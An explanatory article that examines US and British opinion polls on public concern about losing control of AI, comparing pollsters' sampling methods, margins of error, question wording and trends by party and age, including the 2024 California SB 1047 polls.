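# What opinion polls show about public concern over losing control of AI

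## Who runs the polls, whom they ask and what they ask

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have repeatedly asked the public about losing control of artificial intelligence. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. It differs from misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The share of respondents who express concern or want safeguards ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths, partly because pollsters ask different groups of people different questions.

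Two documents made this a polling subject in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). Its best-known passage, reprinted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), describes AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

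Pollsters had touched on the idea before the letter and the extinction statement gave them specific texts to test. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of American polls, includes a 2017 question on whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. The polling firm YouGov asked about a six-month pause within two weeks of the letter, and by the end of July three polls had asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with the extinction statement.

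### The pollsters, their methods and their interests

It pays to check two things about a pollster: how it finds its respondents, and whether it would like a particular answer.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research body in Washington, uses a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that Pew selects addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, and that nobody can volunteer. AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, also recruits its panel at random, and the two organisations pay for its polls. For the Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut, computers dial random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers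 ask the questions. None of the three pollsters campaigns for or against AI regulation.

YouGov, a commercial firm that began in Britain, uses an opt-in panel of people who sign up to answer online surveys. It picks a sample from the panel and weights it, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. CBS News (2026) and YouGov weighted a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. CBS calls the sample "nationally representative", which describes the aim of the weighting, but the people in the sample still chose to join the panel.

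Ipsos, a large commercial firm, is harder to classify because it uses both opt-in samples and a US probability panel called KnowledgePanel. AI Impacts lists Ipsos's 2023 polls on AI only as online surveys. That doesn't identify the type of sample, since most of Pew's respondents also answer online. The reader has to check the method note for each Ipsos figure.

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023 with the declared aim of seeking policies against catastrophic risks from AI. When AIPI announced its first poll, in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, it said its role was to gauge and shape public opinion, and to use the results to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It later called itself a policy and research firm, with a separate sister organisation for advocacy, in *New Polling* (2026).

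The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes the exact questions and overall results of its polls, so anyone can check them. A pollster's interest in the outcome is more likely to affect which questions it asks or which results it publishes than to make its numbers false. AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. An interest can also affect how a pollster presents its results in headlines. In 2023, AIPI announced that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe (the announcement's opening line has 83%). In the full results, 28% thought this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% only somewhat likely.

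University polls, like those from groups with an interest in AI policy, sometimes use non-random samples. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, took its 1,202 respondents from several opt-in suppliers. One of them, Cint, also supplied the panels for the June 2026 poll published as AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also used a non-random sample, of 5,154 people. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) hired YouGov for its first poll, and reports that when YouGov repeated a set of AIPI's questions in 2023, the results were close. That is decent evidence that AIPI's suppliers are not unusual among opt-in panels, but it cannot show that AIPI's or YouGov's respondents resemble a probability sample.

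AIPI's June 2026 poll covers likely voters, while Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac report on all adults. Likely voters are older on average, so age may explain part of any gap between the two kinds of poll.

### What goes wrong in opt-in panels

Opt-in surveys pay small rewards and let almost anyone join, and inventing an identity online is easy. In Pew Research Center's example of the incentive to cheat, five accounts run by AI bots, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat there could make about $22 a month.

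Human cheats are an older problem. Kennedy calls them bogus respondents, people who click through as fast as they can for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. They tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", which distorts the figures for rare views most. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a view held by 80% of the genuine respondents will show up as 81%, but one held by only 2% will show up as about 7%. This fits Kennedy's account of opt-in polls, which often match probability polls on the opinion of all adults, for instance on whether people approve of the president, but have gone badly wrong on rare beliefs and behaviours and on young adults. So a majority view on AI from an opt-in panel may well be about right, while the same panel's figures for people under 30 or for fringe beliefs about AI deserve much less trust.

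Pew has an interest in this comparison because it is describing its competitors. But Kennedy also concedes that random selection is not enough, and that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because pollsters weighted them badly.

AIPI guards against bad responses with an attention check, a question meant to catch people who are not reading the survey. It keeps respondents who fail but gives their answers less weight. This should reduce the effect of careless people, but it probably does little against a language model filling in the survey, which can read the check as easily as the other questions.

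### Kinds of question

The simplest type of question is about how worried people are. In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how concerned they were about AI, with four answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Reports usually add "very" and "somewhat" together, so the headline figure includes many people who are only mildly uneasy.

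Likelihood questions measure what people expect to happen. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. When the same voters were asked to name their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. This kind of ranking question measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people next to other issues. The two results are compatible, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of voters' views.

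Agree-or-disagree questions ask respondents to accept or reject a statement, as YouGov's respondents did with the extinction statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence bias), which raises the results, as do bogus respondents. A forced choice avoids this by making people pick between two positions. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, interviewers asked whether the greater concern was humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. This closely matches the distinction between misuse and loss of control. However, someone who fears both equally, or neither, must still choose one or decline to answer.

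Open-ended questions don't give respondents a list of answers to choose from. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked 1,087 adults, "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" They spoke their answers into a microphone, and the firm sorted the transcripts. The most common worries were missing regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. Only a few people said that even the builders of AI do not seem to be in control of it. Such answers show what is already on people's minds, but someone at the polling firm has to decide which category each one belongs in.

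Even within one type, similar phrases can measure quite different things. Four of them turn up constantly in news reports about AI.

"More concerned than excited" is an answer to a question Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 about the growing use of AI in daily life. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the current wording. A person who dislikes customer-service chatbots can truthfully choose that answer without ever having thought about a machine that resists shutdown.

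*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was "moving too fast". That answer is a judgement about pace, and the reason for it can be jobs, electricity bills or anything else. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked in March whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 51% said yes. The two figures are not comparable, because people can be surprised by a development and still welcome it.

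"Could end humanity" describes an outcome but not its cause, so it would include a plague that terrorists engineered with AI's help, which is misuse rather than loss of control. The word "could" appears in Jain's headline, but the voters in that poll were judging what was likely, which is a much stronger claim.

"Out of human control" is the closest of the four to the subject, but here too the form of the question matters. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports how important people think it is that the government keeps AI under human control. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still call preventing it extremely important. Measuring the fear directly requires a question about AI acting by itself, as in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

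### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that chance in sampling would explain, usually at 95% confidence. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when p is one half, and the formula then simplifies to 0.98 divided by the square root of n. Pollsters normally publish this widest value. For AIPI's June 2026 sample of 1,007 people, it is 0.98 / 31.7, or 3.1 percentage points.

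Yet AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for that sample. The usual reason for such a gap is weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, which makes it less precise. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted interviews that would be as precise is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and half have 0.5, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the sample is worth 800 interviews and the margin grows from 3.1 to about 3.5 points. Real weights can vary far more. In the Program for Public Consultation survey, they ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so one person could count about 18 times as much as another.

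AIPI's 1,007 interviews have a published margin of 4.2 points, which is the margin the simple formula gives for about 545 unweighted interviews, or (0.98 / 0.042)². The precision is lower probably partly because people who failed attention checks were given less weight.

Some pollsters publish the correction as a "design effect", the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 adults. The simple margin is 2.7 points, and multiplying it by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5, which agrees with the published 3.48. Design effects widen the margins of probability polls too. AP-NORC (2026) put the margin for 1,117 adults in May at 3.8 points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, has one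 of the widest margins for its size.

| Poll | Interviews | Simple margin (points) | Published margin (points) | Equivalent unweighted interviews (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 435 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 545 |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 665 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 880 |
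| CBS News and YouGov, May 2026 | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1,320 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2,960 |

A published margin can be small because the pollster left out the correction for weighting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website, gives a margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 weighted interviews. That is exactly what the simple formula gives when every respondent counts equally. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels don't use, so their margins are at best a guide to how much the figures would vary if the same panel answered again. No poll's margin covers errors from a skewed panel or a loaded question.

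The difference between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone. For separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Pew's share of "more concerned than excited" rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Each poll had a margin of 1.8 points, so the margin on the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and the rise could easily be chance. The same rule works for two groups within one poll. AP-NORC gives margins of 5.9 points for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats, so a gap between the parties of less than about 8 points could be chance. The rule does not apply to one answer's lead over another on the same question, because each person who switches between them changes both figures. The margin on such a lead can be nearly twice the published margin.

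## How many people worry about AI escaping human control

Somewhat more than half of Americans expect or fear a loss of control over AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Pollsters more often ask about AI destroying humanity, and between a sixth and two fifths of respondents choose the strongest answer offered. Only a few percent count AI among their most important political issues.

### Questions about control and survival

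Few pollsters ask directly about loss of control. CBS News came close in September 2026, when most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and found that 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The same people answered both questions, so at least 10% thought loss of control was likely but did not say the same about the destruction of humanity. A poll that asked only about extinction would not record this group's concern about losing control.

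The 53% is about double the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument, an online magazine, in mid-2026 that extinction was likely. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that wide. The Argument left out adults who are not registered to vote, and some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" while leaving survivors, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. It would be unwise to treat either number as the public's estimate of the risk.

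Quinnipiac used softer wording in September 2026, asking how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. 73% were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) and 25% were not. But when people had to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. If this sample was about as precise as Quinnipiac's in March, the 19-point lead has a margin of error of about 6 points, so misuse is clearly ahead.

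Many of the 73% may therefore have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded in the poll's release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. Because respondents had to choose one danger, the poll shows that more people put misuse first, but not how much more it worries them. Someone who picked misuse may be nearly as afraid of autonomous agents.

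Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The newspaper rounds the 63% total up to "about two-thirds". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. A person can call a risk moderate and feel calm about it, so "terrified" is a poor description of the 26%. The published margin of error of 2.2 points is too small because it leaves out the correction for weighting. CBS News and YouGov reported a margin of 2.7 points for a poll of the same size in May.

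Politico's pollsters also asked whether AI leaders are sincere when they warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of the respondents thought so, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

All three September polls came in the same month that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Public First began its interviews within days of the essay.

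YouGov (2026) found less concern when it asked 1,099 adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April 2026, how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), 38% were not and 18% were unsure. Part of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73% arises because YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, while almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll took a side. Excluding the unsure respondents raises YouGov's figure to about 54%. The remaining gap of roughly 20 points probably reflects both the wording ("will cause the end" is much stronger than "could potentially threaten") and the news in September, but we can't tell from these two polls how much each contributed.

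In the same survey, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", and 57% were very concerned. Of the fifteen possible effects of AI that YouGov listed, only deepfakes made more people very concerned. When asked whom they would trust more with decisions about deadly force, 53% chose military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems. These answers show a strong preference for keeping people in charge. Ortutay and Sanders report a similar preference, with about 8 in 10 adults considering it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But human oversight can also decline without AI escaping control, for instance when a bank's managers choose to let software refuse loans.

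Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 were concerned about "AI dominating humans". The scale leans towards concern because respondents could say they were extremely, very or somewhat concerned, but the only answer on the other side was "not at all concerned". The closest answer for someone with a slight doubt was "somewhat", which 28% of respondents chose. The other 41% were extremely or very concerned.

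| Poll | Subject of the question | All who expressed concern or saw a risk | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% | 38% very concerned |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | 63% | 17% almost certain |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI causing the end of the human race | 45% | 18% very concerned |
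| Verasight, July–August 2025 | AI dominating humans | 69% | 21% extremely concerned |

### Whether worry has grown

*Data update*, from the statistics website Our World in Data, calls comparable opinion data on AI over long periods "rare" and highlights two recurring YouGov surveys. One covers workers' fear of automation and the other covers whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither measures fear of losing control of AI.

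The best available polling series is YouGov's question about whether AI could cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, 46% of Americans were concerned about this. The figure was 36% in late 2024 and 37% in March 2025. YouGov (2025) reported an increase to 43% in June 2025.

The rise from 37% in March to 43% in June may not reflect a real change in opinion. YouGov (2025) gave the March poll a margin of 4 points, and the June poll had about the same, so the margin on the change is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The reported rise of 6 points is only just larger, and rounding could account for the difference, because a true move from 37.4% to 42.6% would also be reported as 37% and 43%. Strong concern about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by about 5 points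 each between March and June. These increases give less support for a real change than they appear to, because the same 1,112 people answered all the June questions. If YouGov happened to sample unusually worried people, every figure would rise together.

The later poll is better evidence that worry recovered from its low point. The 45% in spring 2026 came from a fresh sample and is 8 points above March 2025, against a margin on the change of about 5.5. The earlier fall was also real, since the 10-point drop from 2023 to late 2024 is well outside the margin. But worry did not rise over the whole three years. It went from 46% to 45%, and the share who were "very concerned" was 18% at both ends. At least until the warnings of September 2026, concern appears to have grown if the comparison starts in 2024, but not if it starts in April 2023.

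The Pew Research Center's series on AI in daily life follows a different pattern. The table gives the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited, from the center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
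| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between the December 2022 poll and the next one, which began at the end of July 2023. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the wording was different in 2021, but this matters little here because the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same. Since 2023 the overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52%.

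Pew's flat trend is a good reason not to use its series as a measure of fear about losing control of AI. Over the same period, concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by 10 points and then recovered, and two questions that measured the same worry would have moved together. Pew's respondents had other reasons for concern. Job loss was already one of the main ones in 2021, and by June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew's question also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who fears extinction but is excited about new medicines may well answer "equally concerned and excited".

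Even the word "control" can mislead in these polls. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That means being able to switch off a feature or refuse an automated service, and someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction could want this just as much.

### Party and age

From 2023 to 2026, Democrats and Republicans in the United States were about equally likely to fear human extinction from AI. iHeart's *Poll* (2023) reported in August that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about this. That 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, since each group had only around 300 to 360 people.

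YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Groups within a poll are small, which makes their figures less precise. But even if each poll included only 250 liberals, and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the spring, the margin of error would be about 8 points for each figure and about 11 for the change, well below the 19-point rise.

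Other September polls also found more concern on the Democratic side. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But as Landymore points out, the 17% who were "almost certain" were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

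President Trump has played down fears about AI and opposed slowing its development, but conservatives were no less worried in September 2026 than in 2023, while liberals had grown more worried. Perhaps the year's warnings alarmed everyone and Trump's dismissals cancelled the effect among conservatives, or perhaps liberals grew more worried because Trump was dismissive. Polls that only record levels of worry can't distinguish between these explanations.

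Older people seem to dislike AI in daily life more than younger people do, but they are no more afraid that it will end humanity. On Pew's question, people over 65 have been the most concerned group in every year. Concern among adults under 30 has almost caught up, rising from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it has fallen by 12 points since 2023. In YouGov's spring poll, 44% of people over 65 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 43% of those under 30 and 48% of those aged 45 to 64. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 for the most likely causes of human extinction, 21% of the under-30s included AI, compared with 11% of the over-65s, a gap slightly larger than chance would explain.

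In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Two years later, weekly users were more likely than not to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Regular users are probably younger and have probably read more about AI, so using the tools may not be the cause of their concern. Still, the result counts against the idea that fear of extinction is just a general dislike of AI.

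### Britain

Worry has also grown in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of warnings about the technology. But "impact", like Pew's "daily life", is a broad term that covers jobs and schools as much as loss of control. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that concerns were strongest around privacy and trust, in a country where half the population uses AI every week.

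YouGov's British question about extinction also differs from its American one. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question is about belief and doesn't mention concern. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably call it realistic, as could someone who puts it at 80%. Someone could also call it realistic without worrying about it. The British answers therefore can't extend the American series or show which public is more afraid.

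### How much it matters to people

Fewer people pick out AI as a threat when a poll lists it alongside others. In YouGov's August 2025 poll on the causes of human extinction, respondents could choose up to three from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and a meteor or asteroid with 22%. Robots and artificial intelligence came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis. When YouGov asked about AI alone two months earlier, 43% were concerned about it ending the human race.

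The limit of three choices also affects comparisons between the parties. In that poll, 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change but only 12% of Republicans did, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. Among Republicans, 18% picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. This looks like the reverse of the pattern in 2026, but the 6-point difference could be due to chance.

In The Argument's poll, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought this but did not place AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore placed AI in their top two, compared with 6% of voters overall. Expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

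Jain's headline that these voters don't care goes too far. Voters could pick only two issues, so someone with a sick parent and rising rent may not have had room for AI. Others may think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do much about it. Some people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may also not believe it in the way they believe their rent will go up. If so, their top two issues are a better guide to what they think.

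Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, suggest another explanation, that the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives. As some evidence, they point to the same poll, in which voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already gone furthest. Jain compares the situation with abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. If the comparison holds, the 6% could rise very quickly after a serious accident. But it is only an analogy, and a loss of control might come without a small, survivable accident first.

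The Argument's interviews also predate the warnings of September 2026 and most of the campaign for that November's congressional elections. AI became a campaign subject, but Ortutay and Sanders describe the data centres that power it as the part that was prominent in major races. In their October report, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter whose main concern was loss of control would have had no obvious party to vote for.

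## How question wording changes the answers

In the summer of 2024, three polls of Californians found 59%, then 28%, then 62% support for the same bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the difference between the polls must come from the questions, because opinion is unlikely to have swung that far and back in ten weeks, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 65% support in early August, at about the time of the poll that found 28%.

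### Three polls on one California bill

AIPI ran the July poll, and Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* lists its exact questions. Rosenblatt (2024) reported the August poll for the firm Bold Decision in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised that poll. AIPI wrote the September poll's questions with Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

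| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do, according to the question | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency; potentially fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for not implementing orders from "state bureaucrats" | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
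| Case for | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Supporters are "fear mongering"; red tape; companies leave; small and open-source developers suffer most | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs away | Power could become concentrated in the AI industry; open-source AI would suffer |
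| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neutral or unsure | 22% | 26% | 13% |

"Small startup companies" is the most misleading phrase in the August question. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question was taken directly from the bill's language and highlighted the passages on financial penalties. Those passages may justify mentioning fines, but they don't support the claim that small startups would pay them.

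Loaded words can't explain the whole gap, though. People in the July poll also read opponents' warnings about red tape, departing companies and harm to small developers, and 59% still supported the bill. In August, Bold Decision presented the fines on startups as a fact about the law and didn't mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, so the question gave people no reason to support the bill. Just before that question, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

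Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign, disguised as a survey, that spreads claims to a very large number of people. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people and reported their answers, so "loaded question" is a fairer description.

AIPI's polls had critics too, and AIPI says it worked with Ball in response. The July wording has weaknesses. Few people will defend a developer who failed to take "appropriate precautions", and the charge of "fear mongering" makes the opponents sound rude next to the calm supporters. But support was about the same on the question Ball helped write, so these flaws probably didn't matter much.

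Support was less firm than the 62% result implies. Later in the September poll, after reading more arguments, 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When AIPI named prominent people on each side and added the argument that the bill would hurt startups, the split was 48% to 33%. In July, only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, and 38% weren't sure. Californians who read arguments from both sides favoured the bill by a ratio of between 3:2 and 3:1, but many had probably formed their view while reading the question.

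### YouGov's retest

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all, while 13% were unsure. YouGov had first asked the same people whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made people more worried before they answered the question about extinction.

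YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens within days. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the question about the pause to after the extinction questions, and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also didn't ask people how concerned they were if they had said AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%.

The screening was unlikely to lower the figure much, because most of the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible would have said they weren't concerned anyway. The change in question order is a better test, but the second poll opened with questions about the end of humanity, which may have raised concern by about as much as moving the pause question lowered it.

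AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, at 46%. Two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. An alien invasion came last, but 25% were still at least somewhat concerned about it, so "somewhat concerned" may not indicate much worry.

Before naming any causes, YouGov had asked how concerned people were about the human race ending at all. Only 43% were concerned, 3 points fewer than for AI as the cause and 23 points fewer than for nuclear weapons. This is illogical, since anyone who fears that AI will end humanity must also fear that humanity will end. The gap for AI could be chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons could not. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it.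 A nuclear war is easier to imagine than "the end of the human race", and naming AI as the cause probably has a similar effect. So a poll about AI alone is likely to find more worry than people felt before they were asked.

YouGov also ran a split-sample experiment, randomly giving different wordings to parts of one sample so that any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. When asked simply about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 57% of respondents were in favour. Support was 61% with the original wording, which cited the open letter and the fears expressed in it, and 60% with a third version that added the critics' arguments. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect here.

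The experiment was too small to show whether the wording changed the answers. Each version went to about 333 people, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333), or 5.3 points. The margin on the difference between two groups is √(5.3² + 5.3²), or about 7.5 points, and weighting brings it closer to 8. Even if the true difference were 8 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time. The observed gap of 4 points is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of 11 points.

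A bigger change occurred with identical wording, as support on the original question fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% in the second poll. YouGov suggests that support was higher at first because the letter had just come out, though differences in the questions asked beforehand may also have contributed.

### "Could", "concerned" and "likely"

The AI Policy Institute reported in August 2023, from its first poll, that 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". That is 30 points above the 46% in YouGov's poll, probably because it is easier to agree that AI "could" pose a threat than to say you are "concerned" about one. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) used the same "could" wording, and iHeart's figures of 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans come from the same result.

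AIPI's question was also about concern, although the word "could" in its description of the result made it look like a question about beliefs. According to the list of results at AI Impacts, 24% were extremely concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, a total of 76%. Another 18% were "not at all" concerned, almost the same as YouGov's 17%. The main difference is that YouGov also offered "not very concerned", which 23% chose. If those people had chosen "somewhat" instead, YouGov's figure would have been 69%. The remaining 7-point gap is not surprising, because AIPI also had fewer unsure respondents, surveyed only voters and asked about a "threat" to the human race rather than its end.

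The same release gave both 83% and 86% as the share of people who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The correct figure is 86%, because the answers in the full results add up to that. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* also reports 86%. This statement did contain "could", so respondents were rating how likely it was that a catastrophe was possible. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very improbable could still agree that one is possible.

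The poll also shows that agreement shrinks as a proposal becomes more definite. After reading brief arguments, 82% of the 1,001 voters polled chose going "slowly and deliberately" over speeding up. Of the same voters, 72% said we should slow AI down, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause. A legal pause would require some people to stop work, which going "slowly and deliberately" does not.

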